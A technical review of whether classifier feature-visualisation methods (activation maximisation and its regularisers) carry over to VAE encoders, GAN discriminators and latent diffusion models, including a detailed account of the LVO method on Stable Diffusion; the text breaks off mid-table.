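# Feature Visualisation for Generative Models: Do Classifier Methods Work on VAEs and GANs?

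## How feature visualisation works, and what VAEs and GANs are made of

Feature visualisation shows what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher picks a unit, which may be a single neuron or a whole channel (the outputs of one filter at every position of the image), and alters an image step by step until the unit activates strongly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009 as activation maximisation, and both names remain in use. Researchers then developed it on image classifiers, networks that take in a photograph and output a label, where it has given a fairly orderly picture of how the layers work. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short notice about the classifier GoogLeNet, describes layers that respond first to edges, then to textures and patterns, and later to parts of objects.

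Variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs) generate images. A classifier takes an image as input and turns it into hidden activity, whereas a generator starts from a latent code, a vector z of random numbers, and turns it into hidden activity and then an image. If a researcher applies the classifier method directly and searches for the input that most activates a unit in a generator, the result is a list of numbers, not a viewable image. The generator can turn those numbers into an image, but that image shows what the network produced after the unit was active, not what activated it. Much of the disagreement about whether classifier methods work on VAEs and GANs is about which of the two a researcher wants to see.

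### Searching for an image that excites a unit

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the method, state the problem as a search:

x∗ = argmax over x of ( a(x) − R(x) )

Here x is an image, a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives that image, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image departs from what natural images look like. The star marks the winning image. No formula gives x∗ directly, so the search goes by gradient ascent. It starts from an image of random noise, runs it through the network and reads off the unit's activation. Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains networks, then gives the amount by which a small change in each pixel would raise or lower that activation. Every pixel moves a little in the direction that raises the activation and lowers the penalty:

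xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a/∂xₜ − ε₂ ∂R/∂xₜ

The two ε are step sizes, which the researcher picks by trial and error. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed while the image changes. The loop stops when the activation passes some threshold or after a set number of steps. It ends at a local peak, so a different starting image may lead to a different visualisation.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the article behind today's standard recipe, lists several options for a(x). The narrowest is a single neuron at a single position. Most of the article's pictures instead target a channel, taking its activations at all positions together. Summing the squared activations of a whole layer gives DeepDream, the hallucinatory images that Google engineers published in 2015. The target can also be a class at the end of the network, where a classifier uses a softmax to convert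 raw class scores (logits) into probabilities that sum to one. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximising the logit rather than the probability. They suggest this is because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the rival classes unlikely, but they allow that the softmax may simply be hard to optimise through.

Maximising the raw score does not require the target to be the strongest unit in its layer. As Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey, an image optimised for the class "hartebeest" will probably also excite the "impala" unit, since the two antelopes look alike. They therefore prefer the logarithm of the softmax, which is higher when the image excites the target unit more than the others. Hidden units have the same problem, since a high a(x) does not guarantee that the image shows anything specific to the unit.

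We can also see what a unit responds to, with less computation, by running a large set of photographs through the network and keeping those that activate the unit most strongly, called its top-activating examples. But a photograph usually contains many things at once. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a unit that fires for a lawn mower on grass, where the photograph doesn't show whether the grass matters. An optimised image starts from noise, so grass appears in it only if grass raised the activation or lowered the penalty.

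However, optimisation shows very little of a unit's range. For one GoogLeNet unit that Olah and colleagues examined, it produces an image that looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. They then optimised several images at once, with an extra term that rewards differences between them, and some of the results had no eyes. The unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture, and its top-activating examples included a spoon of roughly the same colour and grain as fur.

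### Why plain ascent gives noise, and what the remedies do

Without R, the ascent usually produces an image full of fine speckle that activates the unit strongly. The survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune shows one such image, which a network classified as "bell pepper" but no person would recognise as anything. *Probing the Probes* (2025) optimised images for directions in a layer's activation space, each representing a concept such as "boat" or "horse". It also found that the naive method often produces high-frequency artefacts, and it adopted the 2017 remedies.

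Part of the reason is that natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and nothing in a(x) favours them. The architecture also contributes. Classifiers contain layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones (strided convolutions and pooling), and backpropagation through each of them creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Every step of the ascent then adds a little high-frequency pattern to the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert consider this an important part of the explanation but admit that they do not fully understand the effect. They also connect it with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer.

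Such images are off-distribution, meaning they would almost never appear among the network's normal inputs. High activation does not distinguish them from good portraits, and it can even be a warning sign. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity from images. Their optimised stimuli for a face-selective brain region produced a predicted response about four times as strong as a natural photograph of a face did, which they interpret as a sign of adversarial super-stimuli rather than of a truer face. In the lawn-mower paper, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image excites a neuron and how recognisable it is.

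The most direct remedy is to penalise fine detail. Total variation, a common choice for R, sums the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle heavily and flat areas not at all. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect, because a blur acts as a penalty that increases with frequency. Both methods also weaken real edges, since these are fine detail too, and edge-preserving filters help only slightly.

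Random transformation shifts the image by a few pixels, rotates it by a few degrees and slightly enlarges or shrinks it before each step. Speckle tends to excite a unit only while particular pixels line up with the network's internal grid, and a small shift spoils that alignment. An ear moved by five pixels still excites a unit that responds to ears. In effect, the search maximises the average activation over many slightly altered copies of the image, which removes patterns that depend on exact placement.

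The third remedy changes the coordinates in which the search moves. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each. Olah and colleagues let the optimiser adjust these strengths instead of pixels, after rescaling them so that all frequencies carry equal energy. Natural images hold most of their energy in the broad waves, so a wave of frequency f enters the picture with a weight w of roughly 1/f. If the optimiser adjusts a number c and the picture contains w·c, then the gradient for c is w times the gradient for the wave itself, and any change in c is multiplied by w again when it reaches the picture. A plain gradient step therefore moves the wave w² times as far as pixel ascent would. With w = 1/f, a wave ten times finer moves a hundredth as far. Adam, the optimiser that most implementations use, evens out the gradients across coefficients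 and so removes one of the two factors of w. Olah and colleagues treat colour the same way, converting the red, green and blue values, which rise and fall together in photographs, into uncorrelated components.

The new coordinates change which peak of a(x) the ascent reaches first, but not where the peaks lie. The 2017 article leaves open whether this counts as a real constraint or only a faster way to reach the same result. Its published settings combine the new coordinates with the random transformations and run Adam for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. The transformations are shifts of up to 16 pixels, rescaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to five degrees, and then a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

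Researchers still use this recipe almost unchanged, though they now often target the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of raw units. An SAE is an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) visualises SAE features through Fourier coefficients with a weight that falls off as a power of f, and adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients. This penalty changes the objective, because a fine ripple needs a larger coefficient to reach the same strength in the picture and so incurs a larger penalty. *SALVE* (2025) works with pixels and combines penalties on total variation and extreme pixel values with random transformations.

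A later variant called MACO fixes the strength of every wave at its average over the dataset and optimises only the phases, which are the positions of the waves relative to one another. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), this makes the pictures more realistic and lets the method scale to the largest vision models. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) claims that fixed strengths also keep the image within the distribution of natural images. This claim is too strong, because an image with natural wave strengths and random phases looks like cloudy texture. The constraint rules out one kind of unnatural image but still allows many others.

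The strongest remedy is to accept only images that a separate generative network can produce. Generators were first used in feature visualisation this way, as tools for visualising other networks.

### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, built the VAE out of two networks that train together. The encoder takes an image x and puts out two numbers for each latent variable, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together these describe a distribution over codes, q(z|x), which covers the codes that could plausibly stand for this image. The program draws a code from it as

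z = μ + σ · ε

with ε a fresh sample of standard normal noise. Writing the draw this way keeps all the randomness in ε, so that gradients can pass back through μ and σ into the encoder. The decoder then takes z and puts out an image or, strictly speaking, the parameters of a distribution over pixel values, such as the mean of every pixel. Training minimises, for each image,

loss(x) = − E[ log p(x|z) ] + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

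The first term is the reconstruction error. E stands for an average over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image given the code. If the decoder's distribution is a normal one with fixed spread, this term amounts to the squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and here it compares the encoder's distribution with the prior p(z), a standard normal distribution that is the same for all images. For normal distributions it has an exact form, summed over the latent variables j:

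KL = ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ² )

A latent variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the KL term, but it also carries no information about the image. One with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 adds 4.5. The reconstruction and KL terms conflict because good reconstruction requires codes that differ from image to image, while the KL term pushes all codes towards the same standard normal distribution.

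Kingma and Welling derive the loss from the aim of making the training images probable under the model. The probability of an image is an integral over all possible codes, and nobody can compute this integral for a network of useful size. But minus the loss is always a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability, and the gap between the two equals the error in the encoder's estimate of the code.

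The KL term is important for visualisation because it keeps the codes near the prior during training. A user can then generate new images without the encoder, by drawing z from the prior and decoding it. Decoding is not guaranteed to work far from the prior. Almost every value in a standard normal sample falls between −3 and 3, so a search that pushes latent variables to 10 or 20 takes the decoder into a region that training hardly covered.

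### The generative adversarial network

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, did without an encoder and without reconstruction. Their generator G takes a code z drawn from a prior and puts out an image G(z). A second network, the discriminator D, takes an image and puts out a single number, the probability that the image came from the training data and not from the generator. They compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, where each side's progress forces the other to improve. The objective is

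min over G, max over D, of E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

where the first average runs over real images and the second over codes from the prior. The discriminator's training raises both terms, by pushing D towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones. The generator's weights affect only the second term, and its training lowers that term by pushing D(G(z)) up. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains the name "minimax" by this nesting, with a minimisation on the outside and a maximisation within.

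Training alternates between the two networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step for every generator step. They also trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, so log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat and gives the generator hardly any gradient. The replacement has the same fixed point but a much stronger gradient at this stage. In theory, training ends when the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image, though the proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. In practice, the generator may map many different codes to the same image if its training runs too far ahead of the discriminator's.

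GAN training resembles feature visualisation. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) explains that, in GANs with class labels, training the generator is activation maximisation on a unit of the discriminator. Feature visualisation tends to produce speckle because it changes the pixels of one image while the network stays frozen. GAN training tends to produce plausible images because it changes the generator's weights while the discriminator keeps learning, so any trick pattern that raises the unit's activation soon stops working.

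A researcher can encode a real photograph with a VAE and see which decoder units respond as the decoder reconstructs it. A basic GAN has no way to turn a given photograph into a code, so researchers can observe the generator's units only on images it generates, unless they add another network or use a search to find a matching code.

### Which side a person can read

VAEs and GANs thus contain four networks between them, and for visualisation the thing that matters about each is where its picture sits.

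| Network | What goes in | What comes out | Side a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder (VAE) | An image | A mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable | Input |
| Decoder (VAE) | A latent code | An image | Output |
| Generator (GAN) | A latent code | An image | Output |
| Discriminator (GAN) | An image, real or generated | One number: the probability that the image is real | Input |

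Like a classifier, the encoder and the discriminator take an image as input, so the formula for x∗ applies to them unchanged. The decoder and the generator take a code as input, so the same formula gives a code, z∗, which a person can judge only after the network turns it into an image.

The latent variables of a VAE connect its encoder to its decoder, so they can be visualised in two ways. A researcher can search for the image that maximises the mean of a latent variable, which shows what the encoder responds to, or set the variable to a high value and decode, which shows how it affects the decoder's output. The two images may not match.

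### Visualising with a generator and visualising a generator

The literature uses very similar terms for two different tasks. In the first, the network under study is a classifier, and the generator only supplies the images. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) froze both networks and searched for the code z that maximised a(G(z)), where G is the generator and a is the activation of a unit in the classifier. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) did the same for a face classifier with the GAN StyleGAN2. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, visualised features of the vision model DINOv3 with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise in many steps. Such results don't show what the generator's own units do, and it is unclear how much of each picture comes from the generator and how much from the classifier.

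In the second case, the generator itself is under study. The search, if there is one, maximises g(z), where g is a hidden unit of the generator. In the first case, the gradient runs back from the classifier through the finished image and the entire generator. In the second, it runs only through the generator's layers up to the unit, so the later layers, which produce the image, play no part in the search. Success in the first case is therefore weak evidence that the second will work.

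The published work takes four approaches to studying the units of a generative model. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, keep the optimisation but adapt it to latent diffusion models, which run the denoising process inside the latent space of a VAE. Herdt and Maass (2024), in *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, replace the optimisation with a single forward pass, setting a hidden layer to chosen activations and looking at the resulting image. *GAN Dissection* labels units by the objects that appear where they fire, then forces the units on or off to see whether those objects appear or vanish. The fourth approach studies latent variables or directions in the latent space instead of hidden units. For example, Radford and colleagues took the code for a man with glasses, subtracted the code for a man without glasses, added the code for a woman, and obtained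 a woman with glasses.

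## Encoders and discriminators: the parts that take an image as input

Activation maximisation requires only an input that a person can look at, whatever task the network learned. The encoder of a VAE and the discriminator of a GAN both take images as input, and they often consist of the same kinds of convolutional layers as a classifier. A researcher could therefore load either one into existing visualisation code, pick a unit and run the 2017 recipe unchanged.

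The history of the method supports this view. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) wanted to compare the features that various deep architectures learn. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) then searched for the best input to a single neuron in a network trained on unlabelled images. The search held the image's norm fixed so that it could not raise the activation just by increasing contrast. It produced a face, and the test images that activated the neuron most strongly were also faces.

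### What to maximise in a VAE encoder

A hidden unit of the encoder is the simplest target, and its visualisation has the same meaning as in a classifier. The encoder outputs a mean μᵢ(x) and a variance σᵢ²(x) for each latent variable i, and these are less familiar targets.

The mean μᵢ is the encoder's best estimate of the latent variable. Unlike many hidden units, it can be negative as well as positive, so visualising it takes two images. If the variable encodes the direction a face is turned, maximising μᵢ should give a face turned one way and minimising it a face turned the other way.

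The mean also has no upper limit. The KL term keeps it small in training, so an ascent that reaches 50 has almost certainly gone off-distribution. A more cautious search would minimise (μᵢ(x) − 3)², which stops at the edge of the range the prior covers. It could also penalise the means of the other variables, since an image that raises all of them shows nothing specific to variable i.

The variance measures how uncertain the encoder is about variable i. Maximising it gives an image that leaves the variable undetermined. If the variable encodes the direction of a face, this could be any picture without a face, so the result would be hard to interpret. Minimising the variance is more useful because it searches for an image that determines the variable precisely, but the image doesn't show why the encoder gave the variable that particular value.

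The mean can also be used to visualise a latent variable without any search. *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* (2024) took a VAE with 1,800 latent variables and, for each one, averaged the test images weighted by μᵢ(x), a method neuroscientists call spike-triggered averaging. This method cannot produce adversarial speckle because it only mixes real images, but it captures only the part of the response that is linear in the pixels.

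### Latent variables that the model ignores

Visualising some latent variables doesn't produce a meaningful image. If the decoder doesn't use variable i, encoding information in it increases the KL term without improving reconstruction. Training then pushes μᵢ to 0 and σᵢ to 1 for every image, so the gradient of μᵢ with respect to the pixels almost vanishes.

A search for an image that raises μᵢ may still return a picture. Optimisers such as Adam divide the gradient by its recent size, so even a tiny leftover dependence on the pixels produces steps of normal length. Training held μᵢ near 0 only on the training images, and some strange image may well raise it. That image reflects an accident of the encoder's weights, and the decoder's output is the same whatever value the variable takes.

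Researchers can find these variables beforehand. Freund (2023), in *Bemenet optimalizáció neurális generatív modellek értelmezéséhez* ("Input optimisation for interpreting neural generative models"), identifies them from the encoder's output, where their means hardly vary between images and their standard deviations average close to 1. The paper on explaining-away VAEs instead describes a test of the decoder, in which one variable at a time was replaced with its average over the dataset and the change in the reconstructions was measured. Variables whose averaged images showed oriented patterns contributed most, and the others contributed almost nothing.

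### Decoding the optimised image

A VAE can decode its hidden activity back into an image, which a classifier can't do, so researchers can further check an optimised image x∗. They encode x∗, decode the code into a second image, and look for the same feature in both. Encoding the second image shows whether μᵢ is still high. Setting variable i to 0 and decoding again shows what that variable contributed, apart from the others. Such editing is routine. For example, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes encoding a photograph of a face, moving its code along a "smile vector" and decoding it into a happier or sadder face.

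If x∗ and the decoded image both show slanted stripes, the variable stands for the same thing in the encoder and the decoder. If x∗ is speckle but the decoded image shows stripes, the search has found an adversarial input. The variable then probably stands for stripes, and x∗ is a poor picture of it. A clean reconstruction is therefore not evidence that x∗ is a good picture of the variable unless the two images match. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016) describes attacks that work on the same principle. An attacker makes small changes to one image until its code resembles that of a different image, which the decoder then produces.

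The check can also fail for harmless reasons. VAEs tend to blur their reconstructions, so a fine texture may disappear even though the encoder responded to it. Decoding is also unreliable if the search pushed μᵢ to a value that is very unlikely under the prior.

### A direct test on a VAE

There is little direct evidence on VAE encoders. The clearest test comes from a Hungarian student paper by Freund, which was not peer reviewed. Freund studied a VAE with two layers of latent variables, which other researchers had built to imitate the early visual cortex. The model is fully connected and was trained on greyscale texture patches of 40 by 40 pixels. Freund ran activation maximisation on ten upper-layer variables, all of which the model used. Only five of them distinguished between texture families.

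The classifier method also worked here, but not with its standard settings. Without regularisation, the pictures were noise, and more steps raised the activation without making them clearer, just as in classifiers. Shifting the image randomly before each step helped most. With it, the five texture variables gave texture-like patterns and the other five gave oriented edges. Blurring, edge-preserving filters and total variation removed noise but often kept the texture variables from reaching a high activation. Adam, the optimiser in the 2017 recipe, failed on the texture variables when optimising pixels directly, but the related optimiser RMSprop succeeded.

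A VAE's own training loss can also serve as a penalty, an option that a classifier lacks. Freund subtracted this loss from the objective to keep x∗ close to what the model had learned. The loss includes the reconstruction error, so it is similar to a numerical version of the decoding check. In the pixel search, the penalty prevented extreme pixel values and made the search less sensitive to step size, but the pictures became noisier and their structure hardly changed. One possible reason is that the training patches were whitened, which evens out the strength of coarse and fine detail, so this model may have assigned fine noise a higher probability than a model of ordinary photographs would.

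The penalty mattered more in a variant that built each image by passing an adjustable signal through a small adjustable filter. This variant easily produced coherent patterns with pixel values far outside the normal range. Combining the penalty with random noise added to the image at every step eliminated these false solutions and gave the sharpest pictures in the study. The size of the filter, which the researcher chooses, also determined the size of the texture pattern. Freund considers this a useful control, but it also means that the pattern's scale is not evidence about the variable.

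Freund then compared the encoder with the decoder by setting one upper variable to 10 and the rest to 0 and generating an image. For the edge variables, the decoder produced the same kind of edges that the search had found, and the encoder returned values close to 10 for these images. For the texture variables, the decoder produced textures resembling the optimised pictures when it used random samples from the distribution of the lower latent variables, but no coherent structure when it used their means. Freund concludes that this model carries texture mainly in the spread of the lower variables rather than in their means. Checking the texture pictures by decoding only with means, as is common, would have led to wrongly rejecting them.

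The same VAE can supply the images for its own visualisation. Freund adjusted the code, decoded it and passed the image back to the encoder of the same model, so no outside network influenced the picture. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) instead adjusts a VAE's code to excite units in a different network, with a KL penalty that keeps the code near the prior, so both networks shape the picture. Freund's searches over the upper layer mostly gave noise unless the target variable started at a high value. The pictures then resembled those from the pixel search, but the starting code already contained part of the answer.

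These results make it plausible that activation maximisation works on latent means, but they come from ten variables in one small model of textures, and Freund judged the pictures largely by eye. It is still unknown whether the method produces recognisable objects when applied to the encoder of a large VAE for photographs.

### What DCGAN's discriminator responds to

The best-known pictures for discriminators come from a different method, guided backpropagation. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced DCGAN, a convolutional design that made GANs easier to train. They trained it on just over three million bedroom photographs from the LSUN dataset and used guided backpropagation to visualise the discriminator. The method starts from an existing image rather than from noise. It passes a signal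 back from the chosen unit to the pixels, discarding negative values on the way, which highlights the parts of the image that raised the unit's activation.

The paper shows the strongest responses of the first six features in the last convolutional layer. A "significant minority" of the features respond to beds, and others to typical parts of a bedroom such as windows. Radford and colleagues made the same kind of pictures for filters with random weights, which showed hardly any preference for particular objects. This comparison is useful because guided backpropagation tends to trace the outlines in a photograph, so a visible bed could reflect the photograph more than the feature. Six features are a small sample, though, and the paper gives no count of how many features respond to beds.

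Activation maximisation should work on this discriminator too. Its layers use leaky rectifiers, which pass on a small gradient even when a unit is inactive, so a search that starts from noise is less likely to stall. The layers also use strided convolutions, which produce the same checkerboard gradients seen in classifiers, so the search would need the same fixes.

### GAN training as activation maximisation

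GAN training already includes a search of this kind. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* considers a discriminator with one output for each real class and one more for generated images. LabelGAN, an earlier design, trains the generator to raise the total probability of the real classes. Suppose the discriminator gives an image probabilities of 0.3 for "cat", 0.1 for "dog" and 0.6 for "generated". The gradient then raises the cat logit with a strength of 0.45 and the dog logit with a strength of 0.15. Raising both at once may lead to an image that is neither a cat nor a dog.

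AM-GAN, which the paper proposes, assigns each generated image a single target class and maximises the log of that class's probability. If the target is "cat", the gradient pushes the "cat" logit up with a strength of 0.7 and pushes the "dog" and "generated" logits down with strengths of 0.1 and 0.6. This is the log-softmax objective that some researchers prefer for classifiers.

The images stay plausible only because the discriminator keeps learning to assign unrealistic ones to the "generated" class. The paper found that AC-GAN, which predicts the class with a separate classifier that isn't trained adversarially in this way, collapsed more easily into producing near-identical images.

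This parallel is therefore weaker support for visualising a finished discriminator than it may seem, because the search needs hand-made remedies again once a researcher freezes the weights.

### What a discriminator leaves out

Bau and colleagues chose to study the generator in *GAN Dissection* because it must represent everything needed to approximate the images in the dataset, whereas the discriminator only learns what separates real images from generated ones. The theory of GANs makes this objection precise. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

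D(x) = p_data(x) / ( p_data(x) + p_G(x) )

where p_data and p_G are the probability densities of image x under the data and under the generator. Its logit is log p_data(x) − log p_G(x). If the generator draws a certain bedroom exactly as often as it occurs in the data, the logit is zero, however much the generator had to represent in order to draw it. With a perfect generator, the output is the same for every image and has nothing to visualise.

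The formula constrains only the output, so hidden units may still represent objects if doing so helps to detect fakes. DCGAN's bed features suggest that they do. Radford and colleagues also trained a discriminator on ImageNet photographs and passed its features to a simple linear classifier, which classified images from a different dataset, CIFAR-10, into ten classes with 82.8% accuracy. This suggests that a discriminator represents more than its generator's flaws. But a method based on clustering small image patches reached 80.6%, so local texture may account for much of the accuracy. The result also doesn't show that single units represent objects, because the classifier used 28,672 values from all layers together.

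The features a discriminator learns also depend on the fake images used to train it. *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts* (2018) trained a discriminator to separate real images from images with artefacts. The discriminator's first layer contained edge detectors much like those of a supervised classifier. Heatmaps of its decisions often highlighted object parts such as heads and legs, whether present or missing.

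A picture of a discriminator unit can therefore show which evidence the network uses to tell real images from fake ones. If a unit pushes the output towards "fake", its picture may reveal a flaw that the generator keeps producing, and pictures from different stages of training could show when that flaw disappears. These pictures cannot be used to list everything the generator can generate, because it may generate some objects, such as lamps, so well that a unit for detecting them would not help the discriminator.

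One could instead train an encoder to turn images back into the generator's codes, which would give a GAN an image input like a VAE's. *GAN Dissection* mentions this option but notes that it adds complexity and errors. Visualising the encoder's units would also leave the generator's hidden units unseen, because the pictures would describe the encoder.

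## Latent diffusion models: the method adapted and tested

Szokalski and Modrzejewski developed latent visualisation by optimisation (LVO) for latent diffusion models. It is the fullest recent attempt to use activation maximisation on an image generator. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, and concluded that the classifier method transfers if several parts are changed.

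A latent diffusion model consists of a VAE and a denoising network that works in the VAE's latent space. The latent z is a small stack of maps that keeps the image's layout, so the top left of z corresponds to the top left of the image. According to *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025), the VAE's compression drops fine detail that people can't see, so the denoiser can mainly model what images contain.

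Generation starts from a latent of pure noise at time-step 1,000. The denoiser, guided by a text prompt, removes some of the noise at each step until it reaches a clean latent near time-step 0, and the decoder turns that latent into an image. Most programs take about 50 larger steps instead of all 1,000.

LVO visualises units of the denoiser, not the VAE. The denoiser's input is a noisy latent that can be decoded into an image, so in this respect it is closer to a classifier or a VAE encoder than to a GAN generator, whose input is a vector with no picture in it. LVO's results are therefore only indirect evidence about VAE decoders and GAN generators. They show whether a search can work in a VAE's latent space, but not whether it works on the units that turn codes into images.

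### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

A channel in a deep layer often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a channel polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) describes as the hypothesis that a network encodes far more concepts than a layer has dimensions. The network can do this by giving each concept a direction in the layer's activation space instead of its own channel, as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

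Suppose a layer has two channels, and fur activates them at (0.8, 0.6) and feathers at (0.8, −0.6). Fur and feathers activate the first channel equally, so a search that maximises that channel may well return a mixture of the two. A search along the fur direction instead maximises 0.8 times the first channel plus 0.6 times the second, which gives fur a score of 1 and feathers a score of 0.28.

Nobody knows these directions in advance, so researchers train an SAE to find them. LVO uses one that Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, had trained in order to remove unwanted concepts from generated images. Their SAE takes the activation vector h at one position of the layer and computes

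f = TopK( W_enc (h − b) )

ĥ = W_dec f + b

The matrix W_enc gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_dec rebuilds the activation vector from the remaining features. Column i of W_dec is dᵢ, the unit-length direction that feature i adds to the layer. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ, with an extra term that revives features that have stopped activating.

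The layer has 1,280 channels at each of 16 × 16 positions. The SAE has 20,480 features, about 32 of which are active at each position. It leaves 18.1% of the layer's variance unexplained, so a search over its features misses part of what the layer does.

Cywiński and Deja checked that the features correspond to objects. Features for butterflies activated on the butterfly in an image, whatever the image's style or background. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier using an average of 1.9 selected features per object could also identify the object in most time-steps. But randomly chosen features also did much better than chance, so good classification alone doesn't show that a feature represents one thing.

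### Changes to the search

An LVO search targets either one raw channel or one SAE feature. It changes z by gradient ascent and needs the decoder only at the end, to show the result.

The same denoiser runs at every time-step, but a feature may respond to different things at different stages. Making a separate picture for each of the 1,000 time-steps would give an explanation almost as complicated as the model. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore count how often a feature ranks among the 20 most active at each time-step across the training set. They choose up to three peaks in this count, at least 100 time-steps apart, and run a separate search at each.

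Tinaz and colleagues found independent evidence that the stage of generation matters. They trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They could predict the layout of the final image surprisingly well from the features active before the first denoising step was complete. By changing features, they could rearrange the composition early on and alter the style in the middle, but at the end they could affect only small details of texture.

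The search adjusts z instead of pixels for practical reasons. Sending the gradient through the VAE as well made each run about ten times slower, and the VAE's convolutional layers add checkerboard patterns of their own. The price is that z can drift outside the decoder's usual range of about −3 to 3, which gives oversaturated, overexposed pictures. LVO discourages this with two penalties:

R_range(z) = mean( max(0, |z| − 3)² )

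R_moment(z) = | mean(z) | + | sd(z) − 1 |

The range penalty applies to each value separately. A value of 2.9 adds nothing to the sum before averaging, while a value of 5 adds 4. The moment penalty applies to all values together and keeps their mean near 0 and their standard deviation near 1. Neither requires z to resemble an encoded image. A latent filled with standard normal noise satisfies both almost perfectly, since only about three values in a thousand fall outside the range. The penalties can therefore prevent garish colours without making the search find a recognisable picture.

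Another problem is that the denoiser expects a certain amount of noise at each time-step. If it receives a clean latent together with the information that the time-step is 400, the input is off-distribution however natural the picture looks. LVO therefore adds the right amount of noise before every forward pass:

z_noise = √ᾱₜ · z + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is standard normal noise, drawn afresh at each step of the search, and ᾱₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model's noise schedule fixes for time-step t. Where ᾱₜ is 0.25, the denoiser receives 0.5 times z plus 0.87 times the noise. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so if z has a standard deviation of 1, the mixture does too. Fresh noise should also act somewhat like the random shifts used with classifiers.

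The last change concerns where the search begins. LVO starts from an image that the model generated under steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the layer's activations during generation:

h ← h + λ dᵢ, with λ = γ · (highest activation of feature i in the training set at that time-step)

The researcher chooses γ. For a raw channel, the same formula raises that channel. Szokalski and Modrzejewski steer only at time-steps where the feature is normally active, encode the resulting image once, and use its latent as the first z. Since the search tends to end at a nearby peak, they want it to begin in a region where images already look plausible.

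### What the test found

All the main experiments used one layer of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned on images of 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles. Each search ran Adam for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, starting from images made with five fixed random seeds. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged every result by eye, comparing the optimised picture with dataset examples and steered images.

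A simple version of the method, with no SAE and without the full set of remedies, was enough for early layers. It produced clear geometric and colour patterns resembling those from the early layers of classifiers. The proposed explanation is that the gradient from an early layer passes back through few convolutional blocks, so it picks up little high-frequency noise.

In the deeper layer, the steered start was essential, because a random start ended in noise for all six raw channels and all six SAE features tested. With the steered start, one raw channel gave trees and hills, another gave wood with a cavity in it, and SAE feature 27 gave faded flowers.

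Adding the matching noise made no consistent difference. Three of the twelve units looked better with it, three looked better without it, and six were draws. But four of the draws were at time-step 1 or 41, where the formula adds little noise and the two runs were bound to be similar, so the test is weaker evidence about the noise than the count suggests. Szokalski and Modrzejewski responded by running every later search both ways and keeping the better picture. A picture kept from a run without noise at a middle time-step shows what excites the unit under a condition that doesn't occur in the denoiser's normal use.

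Raw channels and SAE features also needed different regularisation. Mild total variation and gradient smoothing helped the raw channels but washed out the structure in most SAE features, which did better with the moment penalty. Longer searches of 1,000 or 2,000 steps helped neither kind and, at the chosen learning rate, brought back high-frequency artefacts.

The main case studies were two raw channels and two SAE features:

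| Target | Highest activation in the search | Normal activation | What the pictures show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channel 25 | 14.3 | 3–5 | Fur, eyes, noses, paws and feathers mixed together |
| Raw channel 1214 | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 | Butterfly-like shapes at time-step 1, noise at later peaks |
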